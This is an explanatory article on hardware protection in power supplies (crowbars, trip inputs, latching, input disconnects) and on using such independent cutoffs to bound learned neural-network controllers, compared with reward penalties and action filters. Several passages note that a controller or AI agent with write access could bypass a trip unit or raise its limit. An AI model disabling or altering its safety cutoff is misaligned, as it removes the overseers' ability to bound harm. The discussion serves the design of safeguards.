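# Hardware protection in power supplies and independent cutoffs for learned AI controllers

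## How a power converter is controlled and protected

A power supply converts electricity from a wall socket, a battery or another supply to the voltage a device needs. Most modern supplies contain a control loop and protection circuits. The control loop adjusts the supply many thousands of times a second to hold the output voltage steady. The protection circuits, which are usually much simpler, act only when a voltage, current or temperature passes a fixed limit. They then shut the supply down or short its output, whatever the control loop is doing.

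This arrangement is relevant to artificial intelligence because engineers no longer have to design the control loop by hand. Researchers have trained neural networks to run power converters, and networks now also steer vehicles and operate other equipment. Nobody can work out from such a network's parameters what it will do in every situation. A fixed device that overrides the network at a set threshold might still limit the harm, but that depends on details that are easiest to see in the power supply.

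The controller determines, moment by moment, what the equipment does. A cutoff is a fixed device with no learned components. It measures a quantity itself and forces the equipment into a preset state when that quantity passes a limit.

### The step-down converter

A computer's processor runs at about 1 V, while the supply in the same case typically delivers 12 V. The circuit between them is a step-down, or buck, converter. According to onsemi's *Methods to Identify Shoot Through in Fast Switching VRM Applications* (2016), a converter for a microprocessor usually turns 12 V into 1.2 V and switches about 600,000 times a second. Rounding to 12 V in and 1 V out makes the arithmetic easier.

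The step-down converter lowers 12 V to 1 V by switching the input on and off, because a resistor that dropped the other 11 V would turn eleven twelfths of the power into heat. A transistor called the upper switch connects the 12 V supply to one end of an inductor, a coil of wire whose other end feeds the processor. Current through a coil cannot change instantly, so it ramps up while the upper switch is closed, and the coil stores energy in its magnetic field. When the upper switch opens, a lower switch connects the same end of the coil to ground. The current keeps flowing into the processor but ramps down as the coil releases its energy. A capacitor across the output smooths the ripple.

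The duty cycle, D, is the fraction of each period for which the upper switch is closed. In steady running the current must end each period where it began, so the rise and the fall have to cancel. While the upper switch is closed the coil has Vin − Vout across it, and for the rest of the period it has Vout across it in the other direction. Setting (Vin − Vout) × D equal to Vout × (1 − D) gives

Vout = D × Vin.

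With a 12 V input and a 1 V output, D is one twelfth, because 11 V for a twelfth of the period balances 1 V for the other eleven twelfths. At 600 kHz, a period lasts about 1.7 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second), and the upper switch is closed for 0.14 µs.

The output voltage therefore depends on switch timing, and nothing in the coil, the capacitor or the switches limits it to 1 V. The same parts would deliver 6 V at a duty cycle of one half, and at a duty cycle of one they would pass the full 12 V to a chip built for 1 V.

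A constant duty cycle would be enough only in an ideal circuit, because in practice the input voltage sags, the switches and wires lose some voltage, and the processor's current jumps when it starts work. The controller therefore measures the output voltage, compares it with a reference and adjusts the switch timing to reduce the difference. The LTM4641, for example, is a complete step-down converter in a single package about 15 mm square. Its data sheet, Linear Technology's *38V, 10A DC/DC µModule Regulator with Advanced Input and Load Protection*, shows resistors that scale the output down so that the intended voltage appears as 600 millivolts. The feedback loop adjusts the output to keep this scaled signal equal to an internal 600-millivolt reference. Many other converters run this feedback loop in software. A microcontroller samples the output, computes a duty cycle and sends it to a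 pulse-width modulator (PWM), a counter circuit that produces a switching pulse of the right length.

### A stuck switch and a lost measurement

Power transistors can fail as short circuits. If the upper switch does so, the 12 V input stays connected to the coil, which only delays the rise in output voltage. With the LTM4641's 0.8-microhenry coil and 300 microfarads of output capacitance, and assuming constant processor current and no losses, a 1 V output would pass 1.1 V about 2 µs after the short, little more than one switching period. It would pass 1.5 V in under 5 µs and 2 V in under 7 µs.

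Processors can tolerate little overvoltage. Analog Devices' *μModule Regulator Powers and Protects Low Voltage μProcessors, ASICs and FPGAs* puts the absolute maximum for some recent chips at only 3 to 10% above the nominal voltage, and warns that an overvoltage can set a chip on fire. Analog Devices' *Bench Comparison of Two Overvoltage Protection (Crowbar) Methods* gives a higher typical range of 10 to 50% above nominal. With either margin, an overvoltage endangers the processor within a few microseconds.

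The controller in this example is working correctly. It detects that the output is too high and commands the upper switch to open, but the command has no effect because the switch has fused shut. Many control chips also close the lower switch to pull the output down. According to Analog Devices' *10A μModule Step-Down Regulator with Advanced Input and Load Protection* (2014), this helps when the load's current suddenly drops but is not very effective against a shorted upper switch. With both switches conducting, current flows from the input supply straight through them to ground, and the outcome depends on which part fails first.

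The other fault is a loss of feedback, which can happen with every switch intact. Suppose a sense wire, which carries the output voltage back to the controller, comes loose or was never soldered. The controller then reads nearly zero while the true output is at 1 V, so it lengthens the on-time to raise the voltage. The reading stays near zero however high the output climbs, so the controller keeps lengthening the on-time. Linear Technology says that in its module, with no negative feedback, the loop can drive the upper switch at the maximum duty cycle the loop can produce. The load then receives a voltage close to the input, much as it would with a shorted switch, but here the controller's own commands cause the overvoltage.

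### The crowbar

The oldest common defence against both faults is the crowbar, a circuit that short-circuits the supply's output when the voltage rises too far. The name supposedly comes from the effect of dropping a metal crowbar across the terminals. *Basics of power-supply self-protection* (Schweber, 2017) describes a crowbar for an 8 V supply that uses a Zener diode, a thyristor and a fuse. The Zener diode blocks current until the voltage across it reaches a value fixed during manufacture, in this case 9.1 V. The thyristor is a semiconductor switch that turns on with a small pulse and keeps conducting until the current through it dies away.

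In normal operation, the Zener blocks current and the thyristor stays off. If the output reaches 9.1 V, the Zener conducts and sends a small current to the thyristor's trigger terminal. The thyristor turns on and shorts the output, so the voltage at the load collapses. The short also draws a very large current from the supply, which blows the fuse and permanently disconnects the power.

The crowbar uses the Zener's breakdown voltage as its reference, which does not change if the controller's own reference drifts. It needs no clock or program. Schweber writes that a well-designed crowbar works independently of the supply it protects, which is why manufacturers can sell it as a small separate board to add to an existing unit. It can also be built around a chip such as Analog Devices' *LTC1696*, listed from $2.90 in quantities of a thousand, which monitors two output voltages and either fires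 a thyristor or turns off transistors that connect the input.

The classic crowbar circuit suits an 8 V supply better than a 1 V processor rail. The Zener's threshold, the thyristor's trigger level and the current needed to blow the fuse all vary from part to part, and Analog Devices warns that these variations together make the response time inconsistent. The thyristor also drops about a volt while it conducts, which hardly matters on an 8 V rail but can leave the load on a 1 V rail above its limit even with the crowbar fully on.

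Analog Devices measured the effect on a 1.0 V rail. Its engineers set an LTM4641's input to 38 V, a harsher case than 12 V, shorted the input to the coil as a failed upper switch would, and tried three different crowbars. With a MOSFET, the usual type of power transistor, the output peaked at 1.16 V. With one thyristor, the output stayed at about 1.6 V, the voltage drop listed on that part's datasheet, even after the input had fallen almost to zero. With a second thyristor, which had a lower rated drop, the output reached 1.7 V before it came down. With either thyristor, the peak came 12 to 14 µs after the overvoltage began, far too late by the calculation above. Analog Devices sells the module that drives the MOSFET, so it had a commercial interest in this result, but the thyristor makers' own specifications list the voltage drop.

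### Disconnecting the input

The LTM4641 combines a crowbar with a second transistor that cuts off the supply. According to its data sheet, a short from input to output stands out among the ways a step-down converter can fail because engineers seem able to make it less likely but not less severe. The module's designers therefore set out to protect the load even when the upper switch is shorted.

The detector is a comparator, a circuit whose output flips when one voltage exceeds another. It compares the scaled output signal, normally 600 millivolts, with a threshold that the maker sets at 666 millivolts, or 11% above nominal. On a 1 V rail, the limit is 1.11 V. When the signal crosses the threshold, the comparator raises a crowbar signal within 0.5 µs, and a MOSFET across the output shorts the load's supply to ground. The module turns off both its switches and holds them off. Within 2.6 µs,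 another circuit discharges the control terminal of another MOSFET, in series with the input, and this MOSFET disconnects the supply from the power stage.

The disconnect transistor cuts off the input, which would otherwise keep feeding the crowbar's short circuit through the failed switch until something burned out. The crowbar drains the energy left in the coil, which would otherwise keep charging the output capacitors after the input was cut off. The Analog Devices design note reports that the output stayed below 110% of nominal during such a short, which seems inconsistent with a trip point of 111%. The 1.16 V measured in the bench comparison is probably the better figure.

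The comparator's threshold comes from its own voltage reference, separate from the control loop's. If they shared a reference and it drifted up by a fifth, the loop would regulate the 1 V rail to 1.2 V, but the trip point would also rise, from 1.11 V to 1.33 V, and the comparator would not trip. With separate references, the trip point stays at 1.11 V when the loop's reference drifts, so the module shuts down.

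The module's control loop and its overvoltage comparator share the sense wires. Linear Technology warns in the data sheet that if those wires are open or shorted to each other, the loop can command the maximum duty cycle while the comparator receives the same false reading and never acts. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the controller and its protection. The data sheet recommends testing the connection before applying power, either on the production line or with an ohmmeter in the laboratory.

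### Trip inputs and latching

A microcontroller that runs a power converter often has a dedicated input for protection. Texas Instruments microcontrollers for motor drives and power converters have six, called trip-zone inputs (Texas Instruments, 2020). An external comparator pulls one low when, for example, a motor current passes its limit. Logic beside the pulse-width modulator then forces the switching outputs to high, low, or high-impedance (electrically disconnected), whichever the engineer chose beforehand. The program does not have to detect the fault or compute a response first.

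This path does not depend on the chip's clock, the steady pulse that paces the rest of the digital circuit. If the clock stops, the program freezes and the modulator stops counting, possibly with the upper switch on, but a signal at the trip input still forces the outputs to their set state. Separate circuits hold that state after the signal ends, and according to the manual, they do not register a trip pulse shorter than three ticks of the modulator's clock. Software selects which inputs can cause a trip and can bypass the whole unit.

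Each input can work in either of two modes. A cycle-by-cycle trip lasts until the end of the switching period, and the outputs resume in the next period if the fault signal has cleared. Texas Instruments recommends this mode for limiting current. When a motor starts from rest and draws too much current, the trip shortens each pulse, and the motor keeps receiving power at the current limit. A converter switching at 600 kHz could trip hundreds of thousands of times a second while still working as intended.

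A one-shot trip, which the company assigns to major short circuits, forces the outputs to the set state. The outputs then stay off, even if the fault signal disappears, until a person or program clears the trip. Engineers call this kind of trip latching. A thyristor also latches by nature, since it conducts until the current stops.

Latching matters because a trip often removes the condition that triggered it. In the case of the shorted upper switch, disconnecting the input brings the output to zero within microseconds, so the comparator no longer measures an overvoltage. Without a latch, the input would reconnect, the voltage would surge through the same broken switch, and the cycle would repeat until the processor or the protection failed. The LTM4641 therefore stays off until an operator cycles its bias power or a signal raises the voltage on a reset pin. A designer can also wire that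 pin permanently high so that the module tries to restart by itself after a delay. A blown fuse, by contrast, requires a technician to travel to the equipment and fit a new one, which Schweber notes is a problem in many applications but a virtue in some.

Controllers for experimental converters require more steps between a trip and a restart. imperix, which makes such controllers for laboratories, expects users to run untested code on them, so its protection does not rely on that code. The company's fastest model registers a measurement beyond its limit within about 0.8 µs. This speed matters because a power transistor may survive a short circuit for only a few microseconds. All switching outputs stop, and the current in the coils dies away. The controller then enters a fault state, which the user cannot clear while the measurement is still too high. The company advises clearing the fault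 only after finding its root cause. Even then, the outputs remain blocked until the user enables them separately.

### Demands, safe states and failing safe

A trip is one operation of a cutoff. A demand is an occasion when the cutoff is needed, such as when the upper switch shorts. If the cutoff does not trip on a demand, the protection has failed. A cutoff can also trip when there is no demand, perhaps because of electrical noise on a sense wire. This does not damage the processor, but it stops the work, and a cutoff that often does this gives its owner a reason to raise the limit or remove it.

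A trip forces the converter into its safe state, a condition chosen in advance because it should do no harm. For a processor rail, the safe state is an output of zero volts, because a processor that loses power usually loses only its unsaved data. The choice can be much harder for other equipment.

A device is fail-safe with respect to a given fault if that fault leads to the safe state. On imperix's controllers, the interlock input and the general fault lines respond differently to a broken cable. An interlock blocks an operation unless a required condition is met. A resistor inside the controller pulls the interlock input low, which signals a fault, so the converter can run only while an external 5 V connection holds the input high. If the cable breaks, the input falls and the converter stops. The general fault lines also signal a fault by going low, but an internal resistor pulls them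 high, so a broken cable produces the same signal as a healthy system. This lets users leave spare inputs unconnected, but it is not fail-safe against a broken wire.

The same distinction applies inside the crowbar. If the Zener diode fails as a short circuit, it triggers the thyristor and shuts down the supply unnecessarily. If it fails open, the supply can run normally for years without overvoltage protection, and nobody finds out until an overvoltage occurs. Engineers can find such hidden faults only by testing the cutoff.

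Undervoltage lockout is an interlock on the input that keeps a converter switched off while the incoming voltage is too low for its circuits to behave predictably. In Schweber's example, the converter turns off when the input falls below 5.0 V and does not turn on again until it reaches 5.5 V. This half-volt gap, known as hysteresis, prevents the converter from repeatedly switching on and off when the input hovers around the limit.

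A watchdog is a timer that guards against a controller that has stopped working, by tripping unless the controller signals it on schedule. On imperix's equipment, it trips when the user's code crashes or when the processor delivers no data by the end of a control period, and the user must relaunch the program before the converter can run again. A watchdog cannot detect a disastrous duty cycle from a program that still signals on time, so the limits on voltage and current have to catch that case.

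### A neural network in the controller's place

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, usually of a neural network, rather than from rules an engineer wrote. In the step-down converter, it would replace the part that turns measurements into a duty cycle, leaving the switches, coil and capacitor unchanged. Tatkare, Topcu and Johnson (2026), in *Flatness-based Neural Network Control of DC-DC Converters*, trained a small network to do this. It takes the coil current, output voltage, input voltage and load resistance, and sends a duty cycle to an ordinary pulse-width modulator. Katayama (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Control Strategy with Direct Gate Control for Buck Converters*, removed the modulator too, using a network trained by trial and error in simulation to turn the upper switch on or off directly, once every microsecond. When the simulated load jumped from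 15 ohms to 1 ohm, the output returned to its 15 V target within 0.15 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for a similar network that set a duty cycle. Both studies tested their controllers only in simulation.

Tatkare and colleagues suggest clipping the network's output to the range from 0 to 1, so that the modulator always receives a valid duty cycle. Clipping still allows a duty cycle of 1, which in a step-down converter holds the upper switch closed and applies the full input voltage to the load. The crowbar and the input disconnect act on the voltage that actually reaches the output. Katayama's design has no modulator to trip, so a cutoff would have to block the signal to the switch itself or disconnect the supply.

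Learned control has also run on real power hardware. In *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a large network to control an inverter, which turns direct current into alternating current. They then compressed the network into a smaller one that computes each command in microseconds, and tested the result on a kilowatt-scale bench. Training rewards accurate voltage and low distortion. Whenever the coil current exceeds a maximum, the network loses reward in proportion to the amount by which the square of the current exceeds the square of the limit. This "soft penalty", as they call it, makes high currents less likely by shaping what the network learns. It has no part in the circuit after training, so it cannot open a switch if the network commands an excessive current.

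## The argument that a cutoff can bound any controller

A trip circuit works the same way whether an engineer wrote the controller or a training run produced it. The case for putting a cutoff around a learned controller depends on this, and it requires five conditions:

1. The cutoff is independent of the controller. No command from the controller, and no fault that disables the controller, can stop a trip.
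2. The cutoff measures the quantity that does the harm.
3. It acts in time, before that quantity can climb from the limit to a harmful level.
4. The tripped state is safe. It brings the quantity back down and does no serious harm of its own.
5. The cutoff stays connected and correctly set for as long as the equipment runs.

If all five hold, the measured quantity stays below the limit plus a fixed overshoot, whatever the controller does.

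### Why the controller drops out of the proof

Call the measured quantity x and the limit L. Let τ be the longest possible delay between x passing L and the safe state taking hold, and let r be the fastest rate at which the equipment can push x up. Then x never exceeds

L + r × τ.

While x is below L, the bound already holds. When x passes L, the cutoff detects this because it measures x directly and is still connected. The controller cannot prevent the trip, so the cutoff forces the safe state within τ. During that delay x can rise by at most r × τ, and afterwards it falls. In a real circuit x can rise slightly further, because a coil keeps delivering stored energy after the trip, but this extra rise is also bounded.

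The controller can still open and close the switches in any order during the delay, and r allows for that. In the step-down converter, r depends on the supply voltage, the coil and the capacitor. No switching sequence raises the output faster than holding the upper switch closed. But the output rises faster if the coil already carries a large current when the voltage crosses the limit, so r has to be the worst case over every state that any controller could have put the circuit in by then. A separate limit on the coil current keeps that worst case small.

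In Analog Devices' bench test of the LTM4641 with a shorted switch, the overshoot was about 0.05 V. A neural network that held the same switch closed from the same starting point could not have caused a larger overshoot.

Proving a similar bound by analysing the network itself would be much harder. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) explain in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that the strict methods usually need a certificate, a function that marks out a set of states the controller can always stay inside. Finding and checking one quickly gets harder as the number of variables grows. The cutoff argument needs neither a certificate nor any facts about the network's parameters, so it can still hold when the network is opaque.

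A network's opacity can still matter if one of the argument's conditions is not met. For example, software can bypass the trip unit on the Texas Instruments microcontrollers. If a network could write to the registers that control the bypass, nobody could establish from its parameters that it would never switch the protection off. The independence condition rules out this access, and an engineer can check that the condition is met by inspecting the wiring and the access permissions.

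Jeffrey Snover has made a broader version of the argument. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), where he is a fellow, Snover objects that "AI safety" treats the technology as a system when it is one component of a system. He advises, "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." This is sound advice for a processor rail, and engineers have followed it there for decades. Whether they can follow it elsewhere depends on whether the five conditions hold.

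### What the limit leaves free

A cutoff bounds only one quantity. An overvoltage cutoff on a 1 V rail doesn't prevent the voltage from falling too low, so a controller could let it drop until the processor crashed or miscalculated. The cutoff also doesn't limit the coil current as long as the output voltage stays steady. Yang and colleagues warn that the coil current in their inverter can keep oscillating even when the voltage error is close to zero, and they added a term to the training reward to discourage sudden changes in current.

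A robotics experiment shows how a learned controller could do damage without reaching any of its limits. In *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control*, Sambhus, Gokce and colleagues (2023) trained a network directly on a machine that drives a pendulum with a 22.6 kg weight using a motor and a spring. Training took 21 hours, 12 of them overnight with no operator present. A low-level controller shut off all motor commands if the joint moved more than 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) from its centre or the force passed 1,700 newtons. The power supply limited the motor current to 1.5 A in either direction, and software clipped the network's commands to 0.75 A.

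The team warns that an untrained network switches abruptly between high currents, which can damage the machine through vibration. The network issued 100 commands a second. If it alternated between +0.75 A and −0.75 A, the commanded current would never exceed half the supply's limit and the pendulum might hardly move, so neither the current limit nor the position stop would act while vibration damaged the machine. A vibration sensor with its own trip would prevent this, but only if someone had anticipated vibration.

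The same machine could also fail the condition on measurement. The position stops rely on an encoder, a sensor that reads the joint's angle. If the encoder slips, its reading no longer matches the real angle, and every position limit is in the wrong place. Sambhus and colleagues addressed this with a video feed and a phone application, so that a person could see the problem and cut the power remotely.

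### A penalty in the training reward

Researchers who train controllers for motors and converters usually handle the current limit through the reward, the score that training tries to maximise. Kazemikia's review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for Motor Control* (2024), uses a penalty for exceeding current limits as an ordinary example of how rewards work.

Yang and colleagues' "soft penalty" is of this kind. Under their published weights, the network loses 0.00001 × (i² − Imax²) when the current i exceeds its maximum, and 0.001 times the square of the voltage error. If the maximum were 20 A, running at 22.4 A would be penalized about as much as a voltage error of 1 V. On these two terms alone, a network scores better by exceeding the current limit whenever doing so reduces the voltage penalty by more than it adds in current penalty.

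How much a larger weight helps depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose each extra amp earns a reward of b, and the penalty is ρ times the square of the excess over the limit. The total is greatest where b = 2ρ × excess, so the best-scoring current exceeds the limit by b/(2ρ). Doubling ρ halves the excess, but no finite ρ removes it. *CSPO* (2026) states that a smooth penalty typically matches the true constraint only as its weight goes to infinity, while some penalties with a kink can match it at a finite weight under further conditions. Yang and colleagues' penalty has a kink because it starts to climb at a nonzero slope as soon as the current passes the maximum, so a large enough weight might put the best score exactly at the limit.

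Even then, training only approximates the best-scoring behaviour, and only for the kinds of situation it covers. The tests Yang and colleagues report are load changes, in one case with component values 20% off nominal, so they give no evidence of how the network behaves in a fault that drives the current towards its maximum.

Yun and colleagues tested how reliably a heavy penalty keeps a learned controller within a limit. They trained simulated quadrotors, drones with four propellers, to follow a vertical loop whose top lay above a 3 m ceiling, so tracking it perfectly meant breaking the limit. They trained ten networks with each method and tested each network on 1,000 flights. With a penalty of 1 for every time step above the ceiling, the worst network completed no safe flights. With a penalty of 1,000, the worst network stayed below the ceiling in 99.8% of flights, although the networks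 tracked the loop less closely on average. In a second task, keeping a vehicle in its lane, even the worst network trained with the heavy penalty was 100% safe.

A heavy penalty can work very well. But the 99.8% was measured only on flights that Yun and colleagues simulated, and it does not limit what the network might do on a flight unlike those.

Penalties work better for quantities without a sharp threshold. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, acknowledges that a penalty is often more natural for something a designer wants to discourage or trade off. Distortion in an inverter's output fits this description because slightly more of it is slightly worse, but a current that destroys a transistor does not.

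### An action filter

An action filter inspects each command while the equipment runs and blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. Wan, Xu and Dragičević (2023), in *Safety-Enhanced Self-Learning for Optimal Power Converter Control*, built an early one for a learned converter controller. Every 20 µs their network chose one of seven voltage settings for a converter fed from 520 V. Before the choice took effect, the filter predicted the coil current one step ahead. Leaving out a small resistance, the prediction is

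next current = present current + (Ts / L) × voltage across the coil,

where Ts is the 20 µs step and L is here the coil's inductance, 2.5 millihenries. If the predicted current exceeded 20 A, the filter discarded the network's choice and substituted one that it predicted to be safe.

Wan and colleagues trained the network in simulation. Without the filter, early random choices drove the current past the maximum, which would have damaged a real converter. With the filter, the current stayed within the limit throughout training, and the network learned faster because it spent less time on useless choices. They then moved the trained controller to a real converter, but left training on real equipment to future work.

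The filter bounds the current as long as its model is accurate. If the coil carries 17.5 A and the next command would put 300 V across it, the model predicts a rise of 2.4 A, to 19.9 A, and the filter allows the command. But if the true inductance is 30% lower than the model assumes, the current rises by 3.4 A, to 20.9 A. Wan and colleagues tested errors of this size and acknowledge that peaks may then exceed the set maximum. They address this by setting the maximum some way below what the hardware can withstand.

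Disturbances cause a similar problem. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026), on a controller that combines learning with prediction, notes that if the predictions leave out disturbances, placing soft constraints on them does not guarantee that the real, disturbed equipment will satisfy those constraints. For example, Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, calls reward shaping "only a soft guarantee" and adds a filter that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any power line would exceed its thermal limit. When Malik forced a line out of service in a small simulated grid, the peak loading with a simple learned controller averaged 1.21 times the limit without the filter and 1.14 times with it.

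The grid survived about three times as long with the filter, but the filter did not hold the limit. This is probably because it replaced a rejected action with no action, which does not relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. A different learned controller, which chose from a set of higher-level actions, kept the average peak at 0.85 behind the same kind of filter. The result therefore depends on the quality of the controller, so the filter is not a true bound, which would hold regardless of the controller.

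Better filters predict further ahead. The one that Yun and colleagues built simulates a backup controller from the present state and allows a command only if the backup could then still bring the quadrotor into a small region of states proven safe. With this filter, all ten of their quadrotor networks stayed below the ceiling in every test flight and followed the loop more closely than the networks trained with penalties. The proof assumes that the filter has an exact model of how the quadrotor moves, as it did in the simulation.

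A filter can also learn its model from measurements. *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (Graf, Moffat and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that enforces a current limit through a predictor fitted to recorded data, though it uses neither a neural network nor a separate filter. In a test on a two-converter bench, the controller was asked for 0.3 units of power with current limited to 0.2 units, and it held the current down and delivered less power. It ran on a microcontroller costing about $10 and made a decision every 10 milliseconds, which is thousands of times too slow to protect a transistor from a short circuit. The team left fault conditions to future work.

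The same questions arise for software agents, where the action to check might be a purchase order. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) argues that a finite reward penalty does not generally replace a hard constraint at run time, and proposes checks that block forbidden actions before an agent carries them out. In a simulated procurement task, no forbidden purchase went through when the checks described the forbidden actions exactly. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks, violations reappeared in proportion to the errors. A check that leaves out a whole class of harmful actions would not stop any action in that class.

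In a converter, filters have another weakness that improving the model cannot fix. A filter checks commands, but a switch that has fused shut no longer responds to them, so the current can keep rising even if the filter rejects every dangerous command.

### A separate hardware trip

A hardware trip responds to the actual current, so it works the same way whether a bad command, a wrong model or a broken switch caused the excess. If the trip can interrupt the current by a path that avoids the failed part, the five conditions alone are enough to establish a bound.

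The cutoff still depends on assumptions about the circuit. If the inductance is smaller than assumed, the current climbs faster during the trip's delay, just as it does between a filter's predictions, but the delay is short enough to keep the error small. With 300 V across the coil and a delay of 1 µs, the current rises by 0.12 A if the inductance is the nominal 2.5 millihenries and by 0.17 A if it is 30% lower. With the filter, the same mistake about the inductance caused an error of 1 A.

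A latching trip has the drawback of stopping the converter. A filter can replace one bad command and let the next through, and a well-trained network may seldom need correcting. The methods therefore work best together. The training penalty makes dangerous commands rare, the filter catches most of those that remain, and the trip handles whatever gets past both. Only the trip provides a bound that holds for any controller and when a switch is faulty.

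Papers on learned converter control often omit a separate trip. *Proximal Policy Optimization-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for DC-DC Boost Converter Control* (2023) recommends training mostly in simulation, building constraints into the learning and deploying the controller gradually, but does not list a separate trip among its safety measures. This may be because many of the experiments have no power hardware to damage. *Learning Higher Order DC-DC Converter Control from Inversion* (2026) tests its network on simulated converters, and *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers* (2026) connects real control hardware to a simulated train rectifier.

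Real equipment routinely has separate protection. Wan and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both used controllers from imperix, whose protection does not rely on the user's code. Motor drives have a standard function, safe torque off, that stops the drive from turning the motor. Analog Devices' *An Interesting Power Supply Monitoring Example from a Functional Safety Standard* describes a version from the international standard for drives, with two channels that carry out the function and monitoring of their power supply.

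### Ed Brown's comparison

Ed Brown, a power engineer and an editor at SAE Media Group, compared crowbars with AI directly on his blog for Tech Briefs. He had previously worked for more than 30 years in high-voltage electronics, on equipment from early CAT scanners to particle accelerators.

Brown's power supplies had two crowbars to short the output. The electronic one acted within microseconds if a sensor detected a sudden rise in load current. It needed power to work, so a mechanical one backed it up. An electromagnet held a metal bar above the output terminals and dropped it across them if the incoming power failed, because capacitors can hold a dangerous charge after the power is off. Brown learned this when he got a shock from a supply he thought was safely switched off.

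He then turned to two uses of AI that worried him, driving and medical diagnosis. He cited research suggesting that neural networks can be unstable in ways that more training data will not fix, and a case in which a medical-imaging result failed to replicate because the original data had already been processed. He advised people to "think like a high-voltage engineer" by foreseeing the ways an AI system might fail, designing it to make those failures less likely, and reducing the chance of injury if one happens anyway.

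This is much weaker than a bound, because it lowers the probability of harm without capping any quantity and relies on somebody foreseeing the failure. Brown's own crowbars did not depend on foreseeing every fault in the supply. Any fault that caused a surge in load current would trigger the electronic crowbar. He did not propose an equivalent for AI, which would need a quantity to measure, a limit and a device to enforce it.

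For diagnosis, his caution seems right, because a missed tumour does not produce a reading that crosses a threshold while a circuit still has time to act. Driving is less clear-cut, because a car's speed and its distance to the obstacle ahead are both measurable. Brown's driving example was a warning system from the Technical University of Munich that learns from occasions when a human driver had to intervene. Eckehard Steinbach, who leads the work, told an SAE interviewer that the system can help to recognise a difficult situation the next time it comes up, but that handling an entirely new one remains a challenge. A crowbar has to work the first time a fault occurs, and it can do so because its designer has reduced the problem to a single measurement.

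## What makes a cutoff independent of the controller

Independence, the first of the five conditions, can fail at any of six points, and an engineer has to check each one:

- The sensor. One broken sense wire can blind both the LTM4641's control loop and its overvoltage comparator. A controller that could falsify a shared reading would have the same effect with every wire intact.
- The reference that defines the limit. If it drifts along with the controller's reference, the limit moves with the error it should catch.
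- The power supply. The same supply fault can make the controller misbehave and stop the cutoff from working.
- The logic that compares the measurement with the limit. A cutoff that runs as a routine on the controller's processor stops when that processor freezes.
- The actuator that forces the safe state. A command to open a switch does nothing if the switch has fused shut.
- Write access. If the controller can raise the limit or turn the cutoff off, separate hardware no longer helps.

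Sharing a part with the controller compromises a cutoff's independence when a single failure can both create the need for a trip and prevent it. The two circuits can still safely share a supply, for example, if losing it always forces the safe state. A wiring diagram may not show everything they share, because circuits also affect each other through heat and stray fields. Circuits designed by artificial evolution have made use of such couplings.

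### A crowbar, an on-chip trip and Safe Torque Off

The Zener-and-thyristor crowbar for an 8 V supply does well on every point. The Zener diode is both sensor and reference, and the crowbar takes its power from the output it protects, which is always live during an overvoltage. The controller uses neither the thyristor nor the fuse, and changing the 9.1 V limit requires soldering in a different diode. However, the crowbar heats up with the supply. The threshold of a 9.1 V Zener typically rises by about 5 millivolts per degree Celsius, so a fault that heated the whole unit by 50 degrees would raise the trip point to about 9.35 V.

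Many microcontrollers for power converters contain a comparator that turns off the switching outputs without waiting for the program. This on-chip trip is usually not fully independent, because the program that runs the control loop sets its limit. When the program starts, it writes the limit to a register as a number, which a digital-to-analogue converter turns into a voltage for the comparator.

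Suppose the converter has 12 bits and covers 0 to 3.3 V, and the current sensor produces 0.1 V per amp. A limit of 20 A corresponds to 2.0 V, which the register stores as 2,482. If a software bug or an electrical disturbance flips the bit worth 1,024, the number becomes 3,506, and the comparator still works but doesn't trip until the current reaches 28 A.

This trip also shares the power switches, the chip's supply, and often its voltage reference with the controller. Some chips let the program lock the register until the next reset, which protects the limit from later errors but not from a mistake in the start-up code.

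The risk from a learned controller depends on what it can change. A network that outputs only a duty cycle cannot change the register, whatever it has learned, but a bug in the surrounding program could. An AI agent that can write and load new firmware could set the limit to any value.

Safe torque off, the function that stops a motor drive from turning its motor, deliberately shares several parts with the controller. A drive turns a motor by switching six transistors in a repeating pattern, and without that pattern the motor produces no lasting torque. In a common design, one channel blocks the signals to the three upper transistors and another blocks those to the three lower ones, so either channel alone can stop the motor.

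Both channels act on the same transistors as the controller. This would be a serious weakness in a step-down converter, where one shorted switch is enough to cause an overvoltage. It is less serious in a motor drive, because a shorted transistor cannot produce the switching pattern that keeps the motor turning. Even two shorted transistors can at most jerk a permanent-magnet motor through part of a turn.

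In the example circuit in Annex B of IEC 61800-5-2, the international safety standard for variable-speed drives, the two channels also share a power supply, and too high a voltage could damage both at once. As Analog Devices explains, a monitor therefore measures the 24 V input and the 5 V and 3.3 V outputs. If any of these voltages is too high or too low, the monitor turns off a transistor in series with the input, and the loss of power puts the drive in its safe state. An overvoltage could also destroy the monitor, so diodes clamp the input to a voltage the monitor can survive. A fuse protects the diodes, so they have to carry the excess current for only a few seconds.

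The example aims for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Analog Devices considers it reasonable to claim that the monitor detects 99% of the supply's failures. If the supply failed dangerously once in a million hours, the undetected 1% would amount to one hundredth of the SIL 2 limit. But the monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the parent standard, does not require a check on the monitor itself, though Analog Devices expects the next edition to require one.

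### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A second channel helps only to the extent that the two fail separately. If each channel failed to trip on one demand in 1,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail together on one demand in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too, such as an overvoltage on a shared supply. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor, β. If p is the probability that one channel fails, the probability that both fail is about

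βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Shared failures contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000, and coincidental ones add less than one in a million. The pair therefore fails about 50 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

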